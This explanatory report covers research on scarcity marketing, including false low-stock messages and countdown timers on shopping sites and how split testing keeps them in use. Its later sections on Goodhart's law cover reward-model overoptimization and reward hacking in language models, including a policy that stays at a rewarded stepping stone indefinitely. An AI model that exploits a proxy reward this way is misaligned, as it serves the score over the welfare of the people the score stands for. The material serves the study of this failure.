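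In Stock and Balachander's model, restricting supply to signal quality suits only some markets. Good products must cost only a little more to make than poor ones, and customers must be unwilling to pay much for a poor product but differ widely in what they would pay for a good one. The market also needs a moderate number of informed customers. If there were none, a shortage couldn't reflect their approval, and if nearly everyone were informed, few people would need the signal. Stock and Balachander argue that these conditions explain why sellers tend to restrict the supply of specialty goods but not staples.

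Balachander and colleagues found that American car buyers had a stronger preference for new models that were relatively scarce when introduced. They compared signalling with two other explanations: that sellers create buying frenzies, in which people hurry to buy before they know how much they will value the product, and that manufacturers can't predict demand. The data gave more support to signalling, but they don't show that the scarce cars were better or that their owners were happier with them.

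A seller can also gain from a shortage that is not an honest signal. Papanastasiou and colleagues suggest that when a new product is scarce, the people who queue for it are those most likely to enjoy it, so early reviews are unusually favourable. Later customers often fail to allow for this. Average Amazon ratings of the first three iPads, which all sold out early, fell as more people reviewed them. In the researchers' model, with a fixed price, creating a shortage increases profit only if the product is *not* much better than people expect. A shortage of this kind would therefore be a poor sign that a product will exceed expectations. It can still leave customers better off overall, because the seller often charges less, although some people later regret buying the product.

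### What the two meta-analyses found

Barton and colleagues combined 416 effects from 131 studies. They measured each as a standardized difference,

$$d = \frac{\text{average with scarcity} - \text{average without}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

and adjusted it for unreliable measurement. Scarcity raised purchase intentions by 0.31. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a scarcity cue was keener to buy than about 62% of the people who didn't. The effects were larger for perceived popularity (0.71) and perceived quality (0.47), so people do seem to draw inferences from scarcity, whether or not the inferences are correct.

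*A meta-analysis on the effects of product scarcity* (Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, 2023) combined 335 effects from 37 articles and found a similar average. The two analyses differ on which kind of scarcity works best.

| | Barton and colleagues: purchase intentions | Ladeira and colleagues: purchase decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All scarcity cues | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| High demand | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Restricted supply | 0.39 | 0.19 |
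| Limited time | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Limited quantity | not separate | 0.29 |

Ladeira and colleagues found that limited-time and limited-quantity cues both had positive effects, with no significant difference between them. They group the two as urgency cues, so their report that "urgency" made no difference refers to this comparison and doesn't mean that deadlines don't work.

Barton and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of high demand and restricted supply, while Ladeira and colleagues found that demand had a much larger effect. One likely reason is that Barton's comparison covers only intentions to buy, whereas Ladeira's "purchase decisions" also include how desirable or valuable people thought a product was. The mix of products may also matter. In Barton's analysis, demand had a larger effect for practical products (0.41, compared with −0.02 for restricted supply),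 and restricted supply had a larger effect for products people buy for pleasure (0.55, compared with 0.17 for demand). A collection of studies with more practical products would therefore show a larger effect for demand.

The effect of scarcity also depends on the product. Barton and colleagues found that it was about twice as large for unfamiliar brands (0.41) as for familiar ones (0.21), as we would expect if people rely on scarcity more when they know less about a product. For experiences such as concerts, restricted supply had nearly three times the effect of high demand. Ladeira and colleagues found a larger effect for products that signal social status (0.46) than for others (0.27), and a slightly negative effect for short-lived luxuries such as pampering services.

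Comparisons within such small groups are less certain than the overall averages. For products that buyers care a lot about, Barton's largest effect is 0.63, for time limits, but it is based on only nine results and does not differ significantly from the 0.50 for restricted supply. Ladeira's test of how much the results vary appears to cover only 225 of the 335 effects. Ladeira and colleagues also used only peer-reviewed articles, which may favour positive findings. But Barton and colleagues included dissertations and found effects at least as large in them, so selective publication probably doesn't explain the overall result.

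### From intentions to purchases

Most of this research measures what people say they would do. In Barton's analysis, 178 of the 193 effects on purchase intentions came from hypothetical situations, though the average effect was similar in the other 15. An earlier meta-analysis, Oruc's *The Effects of Product Scarcity on Consumer Behavior* (2015), found that scarcity increased actual purchases as well as intentions. Perceived quality was one of the 17 outcomes it examined, but the summary does not list it among those that scarcity significantly affected.

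Even a purchase doesn't show whether the buyer is glad of it later. *Disclosing Product Availability in Online Retail* provides rare evidence from a year of sales at an online discount retailer. The shop showed how many units were left only when there were five or fewer, and the notices were accurate. The researchers compared products that had reached this point with similar ones that had not. The notices raised hourly sales by 13.6%, but they also raised the return rate by 17%.

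The retailer's overall return rate was a little over 5%, so a 17% increase would bring it to about 6%. At those rates, 1,000 purchases with 50 returns would become 1,136 purchases with about 66 returns. If all the extra returns came from the extra purchases, customers returned about 12% of those purchases, more than twice the usual share. They kept the rest, but people also keep disappointing purchases when returning them is too much trouble.

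The notices had more effect on heavily discounted products. The researchers had predicted this would happen if people mainly feared missing out, rather than treating low stock as a sign of popularity. They suggest that the pressure led people to compare fewer alternatives and buy things that suited them less well.

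## How do online sellers manufacture scarcity, and what do they gain?

The discount retailer's low-stock notices were accurate, but an online seller can display any number it chooses. A shop with 500 lamps in its warehouse can say that only two are left and still sell all 500.

### A crawl of 11,000 shops

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) reports the first large count of such messages. The researchers wrote a program that browsed English-language shopping sites much as a customer would, adding products to the cart and going to the checkout. It collected text from about 53,000 product pages on 11,286 sites. The researchers used software to group similar phrases, then read the groups to find *dark patterns*, which are interface designs that benefit a company by coercing, steering or deceiving people into choices they might not otherwise make.

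*Dark Patterns at Scale*, a 2019 study of about 11,000 shopping sites, found 1,818 designs that coerce, steer or deceive users. They appeared on 1,254 sites, or 11% of the total. Messages about stock, deadlines and other shoppers made up 81% of the designs.

| Message | Number found | Sites | Found to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stock | 632 | 581 | 17 |
| Countdown timer | 393 | 361 | 157 |
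| Other shoppers' activity | 313 | 264 | 29 |
| Limited time, with no date given | 88 | 84 | not tested |
| High demand | 47 | 43 | not tested |

A message could count as a dark pattern without being false, so the table also includes accurate "3 left in stock" messages. To find false timers and stock figures, the researchers had the program revisit the sites every four hours for five days. They called a timer deceptive if it restarted with the same offer, or if the offer was still valid after the timer ran out. By that test, 40% of the timers were deceptive, and these appeared on 140 sites.

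The 17 false stock messages are a minimum. The researchers set aside any site whose stock figures stayed the same between visits, so they would have missed a shop that always claimed to have two left. They also didn't count some odd cases as false. The shoe shop 6pm.com showed "Only X left" on nearly all its products, and told visitors they had "just missed" items that had been out of stock for days. Of the 47 high-demand messages, 38 appeared regardless of the product.

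### Where the false numbers come from

Of the 17 sites with false stock figures, 16 lowered the figure on a fixed schedule. For example, the code might set the count to 30 each morning and subtract one every half hour, whether or not anyone buys anything. The other site picked a random number each time the page loaded. Some of the false activity messages also used random numbers, such as the number of people "currently viewing" a product. The second-hand clothing shop ThredUp announced sales by combining invented names and places with products from a list that never changed.

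Regulators have found much the same code more recently. CCS's *Three Online Retailers Caught Using False Urgency Tactics and Misleading Claims* (2026) describes an investigation by Singapore's consumer regulator. On one retailer's site, the number of people "looking at this product right now" was random. A mattress shop's checkout warned that it would hold the order for only a few minutes, but the timer had no effect on whether people could buy. The shop also advertised a one-week flash sale in January, renamed it for Valentine's Day and then for Chinese New Year, and kept it going under new names for nearly two years. A third company put "Almost sold out" labels on products at random, even though it made goods to order and held little or no stock.

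A shop doesn't have to write any of this itself. Eight of the 17 sites in the 2019 crawl took their false stock figures from ready-made add-ons, such as Hurrify, a popular app for the e-commerce platform Shopify. deceptive.design's *Chapter 15* says that shopkeepers can usually set up such apps honestly, but that some of the apps make it easy to set them up dishonestly. One of the Singapore retailers said it had based its website on a template bought from an overseas vendor.

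Mathur and colleagues traced some of the suppliers through pop-ups about recent purchases. If a page announced that Jane from Washington had just bought something, they searched the data the page had received for "Jane" and "Washington" and noted whose server had sent it. They found 22 companies, whose code was on 1,066 of the shopping sites. Twelve of the 22 also offered scarcity or urgency messages. Two suppliers openly advertised fake orders, one of them on a page titled "Fake it till you make it", though having a supplier's code on a site doesn't mean that the shop displays anything false. Beeketing, the most widely used supplier, had a plugin that let shops type in made-up sales, which Shopify temporarily removed.

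### Newer counts

In early 2024, officials from 27 consumer authorities examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. The US consumer regulator, the FTC, reported that about 76% of them used at least one possible dark pattern. The most common patterns hid information or used the page layout to steer people, so the figure doesn't measure false scarcity.

The European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026) covers 314 online traders during the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales. It reports that 18% of them used pressure selling, such as countdown timers or claims that a product was running out. More than half of these cases were misleading, so at least 9% of all the traders misled customers this way. In the 2019 crawl, at most 157 sites, or 1.4%, had a false timer or stock figure. We can't conclude that the practice has become six times as common,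 because the European officials looked during a sales season and were not limited to what a program could detect.

The results of other checks vary just as widely. ACM, the Dutch consumer regulator, scanned thousands of shops and found hundreds of timers. When 41 of them ran out, the deal continued or a new timer started with an offer at least as good. AAP's *Consumer watchdog chomps down on Black Friday swindlers* reports that about half of 50 Australian sellers made concerning claims, but these included inflated original prices as well as timers that reset.

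### How split testing keeps a false timer

Shops can find out which message sells best by running a *split test*, also known as an A/B test:

1. The shop makes two versions of a page that differ in one feature, such as a timer.
2. Software assigns each visitor to a version at random, and shows returning visitors the version they saw before.
3. The software records what each visitor does.
4. The shop compares the two groups on a chosen measure, such as purchases per visitor.
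5. The shop shows the winning version to everyone and tests the next change against it.

Random assignment matters because sales go up and down for many reasons. *The Time is Ticking*, a master's thesis on false timers (Tiemessen, 2022), gives the example of Amazon's Kindle, whose sales surged when Oprah Winfrey called it her new favourite thing. Anyone comparing sales before and after a redesign that week might have credited the redesign. A split test would have assigned Winfrey's fans to both the old and new designs at random, so the surge would not have been mistaken for an effect of the redesign.

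A hypothetical shop runs two tests, showing each version to half a million visitors. It first compares a page without a timer to one with an honest timer, which stops when the sale ends. The honest timer does better, so the shop then tests it against a timer that restarts for every visitor. The table assumes that the honest timer does equally well in both tests.

| Version | Purchases | Returned later | Kept |
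|---|---|---|---|
| No timer | 15,000 | 750 (5%) | 14,250 |
| Honest timer | 15,450 | 927 (6%) | 14,523 |
| Restarting timer | 15,900 | 1,590 (10%) | 14,310 |

A shop that counts purchases will adopt the restarting timer, because each step raised sales by about 3%. If it waited a few weeks and counted the purchases people kept, it would stay with the honest timer. The return rates in this example are invented, and counting returns wouldn't always change the shop's choice. At the discount retailer, returns rose too little to cancel out the extra sales. Return counts also miss disappointed customers who didn't bother to send anything back.

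According to Tiemessen, many companies first used rapid split testing to gain users, then used it to raise revenue when growth slowed. They kept whichever design earned the most, even when it was a dark pattern.

Split testing may also help explain why popular sites used more of these designs in the 2019 crawl. Mathur and colleagues report a correlation of −0.62 between a site's popularity rank, where 1 is the most visited, and the presence of a dark pattern. Only 11% of sites had one, which is too few to produce such a strong correlation across individual sites, so they probably compared groups of sites with similar ranks. They don't explain the pattern, but small shops may have too few visitors to measure small gains. If 3% of visitors buy something, a shop needs roughly 575,000 visitors per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3% rise in purchases. With 1,000 visitors a day, the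 test would take more than three years. Alternatively, popular shops may buy more marketing software, or the designs may have helped make them popular.

Most shops probably don't test many designs on their own. *An Empirical Meta-analysis of E-commerce A/B Testing Practices*, described in the Baker Retailing Center's *Funded PhD Research*, covered nearly 2,000 split tests by more than 200 companies over more than three years, an average of fewer than ten tests per company. By comparison, Moskowitz tried 61 formulas for a single soda. The meta-analysis found that price promotions worked best early in a visit and shipping offers worked best near the checkout. Suppliers extend this testing, because a company that provides the same tool to a hundred shops can learn from all of them and sell the winning design to the next shop.

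### How much does it raise sales?

The largest set of published results comes from one of these suppliers, Qubit, which sold shops tools for testing and personalizing their websites. In 2017 Browne and Jones combined 6,700 online experiments for the company. According to the trade publication Marketing Dive, the data covered more than two billion visits and 120 million purchases, and the accounting firm PwC provided assurance on them. Pointing out items low in stock raised revenue per visit by an average of 2.9%, showing which products were popular raised it by 2.3%, and setting a time limit raised it by 1.5%. Digital Commerce 360 reports that only four of the 29 techniques studied raised revenue by at least 1%, and that changing colours or redesigning pages had practically no effect.

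The average gain from low-stock messages, 2.9%, would be worth $290,000 a year to a shop with $10 million in sales, and adding a line of text costs almost nothing. The gain is much smaller than the 13.6% rise at the discount retailer, but that figure covered only products that were about to run out, while Qubit's covers everything a visitor might buy. Qubit, one of the 22 suppliers in the 2019 crawl, had an interest in the result because it sold scarcity and urgency messages. Its averages also don't separate true messages from false ones, so they don't show how much the false ones earn.

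Tiemessen tested a false timer in a mock online shop, where 245 people from the European Union spent an imaginary work budget on an office chair. The chair came in black or grey and cost $260 either way. One group saw only these two options. A second group saw the grey chair marked as reduced from $320. A third group saw the same reduction with a seven-minute timer that restarted whenever they reloaded the page.

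The grey chair was chosen by 17% of people who saw no offer, 56% of those who saw the discount, and 46% of those who saw the discount with the timer. The supposed discount more than tripled the chair's share, although it saved nobody any money compared with buying the black one. The timer seems to have put some people off, and a few said they avoided the offer because it looked fake or "sketchy". But the difference between the two discount groups was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with the timer having any effect from a 25-point fall in the chair's share to a 5-point rise.

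Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered large samples of Americans a service of doubtful value. People shown a mild set of dark patterns were more than twice as likely to sign up as a control group, and those shown an aggressive set were almost four times as likely. Each set combined several designs, so the researchers also tested designs separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse were the most effective. Messages telling people to act immediately didn't make them more likely to sign up.

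However, *SusBench* (2025), a paper on how these designs affect AI shopping agents, cites an experiment by Koh and Seah in which false timers and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older people. Neither of the negative results rules out a gain as small as Qubit's. An experiment with 245 people has no realistic chance of detecting a 1.5% increase in revenue, but a large shop can detect it and profit from it.

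Limited-time offers that work in physical shops may not work online, according to *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail*, in which Hmurovic, Lamberton and Goldsmith combined earlier results with new experiments. Barton's and Ladeira's meta-analyses both found that time limits had positive effects, but much of that research asked people to imagine a purchase. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals*, Lamberton suggests that online shoppers resist these offers because they can easily look elsewhere, whereas someone who dislikes a physical shop's tactics has to drive to another one.

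### What do buyers lose?

A false notice can cost people money by stopping them from comparing prices. In the earlier hotel example, a 40% risk of losing the room made waiting cost the traveller $12 on average. Suppose another evening of looking at hotels would save $8. The traveller should book now if the risk is real. But if the hotel has plenty of rooms and the true risk is 2%, waiting costs only 60 cents, so a traveller who books now because of the notice loses $7.40 on average. Someone who would have booked that night anyway loses nothing.

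Nobody seems to have measured this loss in real purchases. A researcher would have to know what each buyer would have found by looking further, and a shop's sales records don't contain that. The regulators found that shops often give wrong information about prices. In the European check, 30% of traders calculated their discounts incorrectly, and one of the Singapore retailers compared its prices with "original" ones that it had never charged. These findings don't show that buyers overpaid, because the prices could still have been fair.

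The evidence on returns is also indirect, because the extra returns at the discount retailer followed true notices. False notices might lead to more returns, since people may discover that the deal never ended, or to fewer, since many will never find out.

Researchers studying regret have mostly had to rely on what people say. When Tiemessen asked participants whether timers influenced them when they shopped online, 93 of the 245 said yes. Some described feeling rushed or panicked, and one expected to feel stupid after paying. Tiemessen had already explained dark patterns and how false timers work, which probably encouraged critical answers. The participants also hadn't bought anything with their own money. A better study would survey real customers a month after a shop had randomly shown them a false timer, a true one or none, and ask whether they were glad of what they had bought. Shops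 that run split tests already have the random groups, so they would mainly need to add the survey.

### When shoppers stop believing

People who have seen enough false notices may start to discount all of them. Hmurovic and colleagues argue that limited-time offers online make shoppers more aware that the shop may be using a sales tactic. Some of Tiemessen's participants said they avoided shops that used false timers, or avoided anything with a timer. Others were not bothered, and 31 comments described dark patterns as ordinary marketing.

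Distrust also hurts sellers whose notices are true. Suppose the traveller learns that half of all "1 room left" notices are false. The average risk of losing the room is then 21%, halfway between 40% and 2%, and waiting costs an average of $6.30. Another evening of searching is still worth $8, so the traveller keeps looking. If this notice was true, the traveller would have been better off booking, and an honest hotel has lost a customer. In the 2026 cases, the head of the Singapore regulator warned that dark patterns erode trust in online shopping and that honest businesses need protection from competitors who use them.

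It is unclear how far false notices have weakened shoppers' response to accurate ones. The accurate notices at the discount retailer still raised sales considerably, so its customers were still paying attention to them. No study described here compares how shoppers respond to accurate notices before and after they encounter false ones, which would be the most direct test.

Distrust may also do little to discourage sellers from using subtler designs. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments, mild dark patterns more than doubled sign-ups without the strong backlash that aggressive ones provoked. A shop that tracks complaints as well as sales would therefore drop the aggressive version and keep the mild one. Less educated people were especially likely to accept the offer under mild pressure, so the designs that remain in use may harm them the most.

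## Why can wider search break a judgment that used to work?

A shop that keeps its best-selling page and a food company that launches its best-liked recipe are both choosing the option that scored highest. An option can score highest because it is good or because people overrated it, and in most cases both contribute. This is usually harmless, but a small mathematical example shows how it can go badly wrong.

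Suppose that

$$J = V + E$$

where $V$ is an option's value (how much it would add to someone's welfare), $E$ is the error in the judgment, and $J$ is the judgment itself. $V$ and $E$ are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone draws $n$ options at random and keeps the one with the highest $J$.

Value and error have equal variance here, so on average half of a high score is value and half is error. More generally, the share that is value is the variance of $V$ divided by the combined variance of $V$ and $E$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this rule for normal distributions. The best of 10 options has an average score of 2.18 and an average value of 1.09. The average value rises to 1.77 for the best of 100 and 2.29 for the best of 1,000.

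Anyone who took the scores at face value would be disappointed every time, and more so as the search widened. This is the *optimizer's curse*, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) traces to a 1984 paper by Harrison and March. A wider search still helps, because the best of 1,000 is worth more than twice as much as the best of 10. Moskowitz's team averaged only 64 tastings for each of its 61 soda formulas, so luck probably raised the top formula's score. Tasting that formula again would correct its score, and it would probably still be a good soda.

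### One bad option in a thousand

Now suppose one option in 1,000 has a value of −3 and an error of +10, for a score of 7. Only about one ordinary option in 2.7 million scores higher, so a flawed option almost always wins if the search includes one.

| Options searched | Chance of including a flawed option | Winner's average score | Winner's average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.05 |
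| 100 | 10% | 3.9 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.1 | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 7.0 | −3.0 |

With 1,000 options, for example, there is a 37% chance of an ordinary winner worth about 2.29 and a 63% chance of a flawed one worth −3, for an average of −1.05. The winner's average score keeps rising as options are added. Only the number of options changes. People judge exactly as they did before, and across all options $J$ still has a correlation of about 0.68 with $V$, compared with 0.71 if there were no flawed options.

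Small searches can add up. A company that tries 60 new recipes a year and always keeps the best so far will have tried 1,800 after 30 years. If one recipe in 1,000 is flawed in this way, there is an 83% chance that the company has found at least one. A computer can generate that many recipes much faster. The researchers who designed burgers with AI generated a million, so a flaw that affected one recipe in 1,000 would have affected about 1,000 of them.

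Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way. Suppose the replies are like the options in the table and the reward is $J$. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for differing from the starting model. As $\beta$ falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5, the average value of the ideal tuned model's replies falls from 0.41 to −0.15 to −2.8. Gans (2026) also finds in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that training on human feedback can amplify an error in the learned reward.

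### Why a check on ordinary samples misses the problem

A careful company might test its judgment before relying on it, by drawing 100 options at random, measuring their real value and comparing the results with the scores. But there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 would be flawed. The company would need to check about 3,000 options to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. It might also dismiss that one as an oddity, because the scores would still correlate well with real value overall.

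The company tests typical options but uses winners. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that typical outputs avoid this kind of failure, but optimizing too hard leaves the typical range. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models. Checking winners is more informative, because of ten winners from separate searches of 1,000 options, about six would be flawed. But someone would have to measure their value without relying on the score, which is hard when a food's effects take decades to appear.

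An imperfect score doesn't always lead to a decline. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a score that overrates every option by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. Wahi also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that as a search widens, true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The example in the table eventually recovers too. With ten million options, the search would probably find an ordinary one that scored above 7, and the winner's average value would climb back to about 3.6, but tasting that many sodas is impractical.

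### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". This is the original form of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen.

| Variant | How the measure and the goal come apart | Example from food or shopping |
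|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | The top soda formula is probably a little overrated |
| Extremal | Selection reaches options unlike those where the link held | Sweetness goes with ripeness in fruit but not in candy |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing the goal | Sugar sweetens a gel without ripening any fruit |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | A shop lowers its stock count on a schedule because shoppers respond to low stock |

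Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional errors unavoidable because no measure is exact. These errors explain why the winners in the opening example were only half as good as their scores, but not why a wider search would do harm. The flawed options are a case of extremal failure.

Extremal failure can occur because a simple rule fits only the range in which people learned it. A company that tested only lightly sweetened sauces might conclude that more sugar always makes a sauce more appealing, and miss the bliss point. Extremal failure can also occur because the world works differently outside the familiar range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which depends on height differently above a certain layer of the atmosphere.

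Even if the sugary gel were only as sweet as an apple, it would still contain no fruit. Avoiding very sweet foods would therefore not make sweetness a reliable sign of fruit again.

Adversarial failure can happen when people have different goals, even if nobody means harm. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which may not be true, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Shoppers who hurry to buy whatever is running out similarly reward shops for displaying low stock numbers.

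### When the judgment leaves something out

Even without rare flaws or random errors, a judgment can go wrong if it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot that optimizes a proxy based on only some of them. The person is better off when any attribute increases, but the attributes compete for limited resources.

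Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase the proxy's value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no attribute can fall below 0.

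| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization first makes people better off, because revenue and engagement were low to begin with, and then makes them worse off than they were at the start. A company that looked only at these proxies would see steady improvement.

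The possible loss depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In the example, they can't fall below 0, which limits the loss. The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute will eventually make the person arbitrarily worse off.

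This model fits much of the evidence on food better than the rare-flaw example does. In the feeding trials, people liked the diets about equally but needed many more calories to feel full on some of them. A company that tests only for liking would have no reason to avoid foods that are less filling for their calories, and could choose them because they are cheap. Lunchables fit too, because their makers chose what to keep in the tray based on sales, cost and shelf life. Similarly, a split test that counts purchases but not returns or regret leaves out part of what matters to shoppers.

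The theorems describe the end of optimization, when improving one attribute means sacrificing another. Before that point, a company may be able to improve several things at once. The AI-designed mushroom burger, for example, matched the Big Mac's score with a much smaller environmental impact. So even when a proxy is incomplete, researchers have to measure what it left out before they can conclude that a product has become worse for people.

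A proxy can reward the wrong thing as well as omit the right one. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward $M$ for reaching its goal, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy matches the true reward, except that it also gives $M/20$ for remaining at a stepping stone on the way. The policy that scores highest on the proxy is to stay at the stepping stone indefinitely. Pleasure in energy-rich food may be a similar mistake, because energy was once a means of survival, and people still enjoy the food when they already have plenty.

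### When a few errors are enormous

Random errors can also ruin a judgment if very large ones are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger. If two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, it is most likely because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

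They return to the sum $J = V + E$ and assume that value and error are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed, and that very high values are much rarer than very large errors. They then prove that

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + E \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

The left side is the average value of options that score at least $t$, as $t$ rises without limit. The right side is the average value of all options. In the limit, choosing the top scorers is no better than choosing at random, a result known as catastrophic Goodhart. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, and value has no upper limit, the average value of the top scorers instead grows without limit.

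In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Kwa's result is the weak form, while the example with one flawed option in 1,000 is the strong form because its winners end up far worse than average. This happens because the biggest errors belong to the worst options. It doesn't require a heavy tail, since no error in the example is larger than about 10.

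A penalty on KL divergence from the starting model may not help when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and a tuned model raises that chance to $10/t$, which adds at least 10 to its average score. At $t = 1{,}000$, the tuned model makes such errors 1% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.15. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the divergence is only about 0.0003, so the model can gain the same reward with almost no penalty. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, raising the chance to 1% at $t = 1{,}000$ would require a divergence of about 5,000.

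Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a language model with one of them. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, though one set of plots was ambiguous. They then searched for the highest-scoring text. Using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. This is reasonable evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those models. But they could search only a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

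Even light-tailed errors can break a judgment if they depend on value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the judgment is exact for very good and very bad options but has a random error, averaging zero, for middling ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling options with lucky errors, so the average value of the top scorers returns to that of a random option. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes the law without assuming errors are independent of value.

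Heavy-tailed errors probably don't explain failures in taste tests, because a rating on a 100-point scale can't be off by more than 100 points. Errors in sales figures have no such limit, because a thousand buyers may all be copying the first two. Uneven errors also seem plausible in shopping. Scarcity raised purchase intentions about twice as much for unfamiliar brands as for familiar ones, so it may inflate judgments most for the brands people know least.

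### When people take more than they want

In the models so far, people misjudge what is good for them or a proxy omits it. The model with two selves, by Kleinberg and colleagues, adds the possibility that people keep choosing something after they have stopped wanting it. It has four parameters, which we can apply to a bowl of potato chips:

- $v$ is the average value of a chip to the forward-looking self while it still wants chips.
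- $W$ is the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
- $q$ is the chance, after each chip, that the forward-looking self wants another.
- $p$ is the chance that a chip makes the impulsive self reach for the next one, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*.

The average number of chips eaten, $T$, and the average welfare from eating them, $S$, are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

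The first part of each formula covers the chips the person wants. The second covers those they eat afterward, which bring no value and use up time. The table uses $v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Food | $q$ | $p$ | Amount eaten | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chips | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Moreish chips | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish chips | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| A food people want for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

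If moreishness rises to about 0.83, the person eats ten chips and gets no welfare from them. A host who sees ten servings disappear can't tell this case from the one in the last row. If the chips become any more moreish, the forward-looking self does better by avoiding the bowl, and consumption drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes consumption always leaves the person with zero welfare.

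Food may also get tastier as it gets more moreish. If $v$ rises with moreishness, as $2 + 0.8p$, welfare increases from 5 to a peak of 6 at $p = 0.5$, then falls to zero at about $p = 0.9$. Whether more moreishness helps therefore depends on how much there is already.

The model fits cases in which people want something more without liking it more, such as the snack auction and the cookie-jar experiment. It also fits the discount retailer, where low-stock notices raised both sales and returns, as we would expect if some buyers acted on impulse and reconsidered later. It fits the feeding trials less well. Many people there seem to have eaten until they felt full, so they were probably following a misleading feeling rather than overriding their own wishes. The model also leaves out how past eating changes later tastes, so it can't explain why people who avoid salty food come to prefer less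 salt.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that restaurants know the nutritional content of what they sell, whereas online platforms usually can't observe how much their users benefit. New foods also reach the market more slowly than new online content. A food company therefore has more opportunity than a platform does to notice that its judgment is failing, if it looks.

### Measuring the rise and fall

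Language models let researchers vary the amount of search and observe the whole curve. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, and optimized a language model against each small model.

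They measured optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, where log is the natural logarithm. The true score, $R$, followed different curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

They fitted the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the data, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster initial gain, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the peak would come at $d = 2$, or about 150 replies, and the gain would disappear at $d = 4$, or about 24 million replies. The reinforcement learning curve peaks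 at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Its formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The true score declined less with larger reward models. Training on more comparisons generally helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their training settings.

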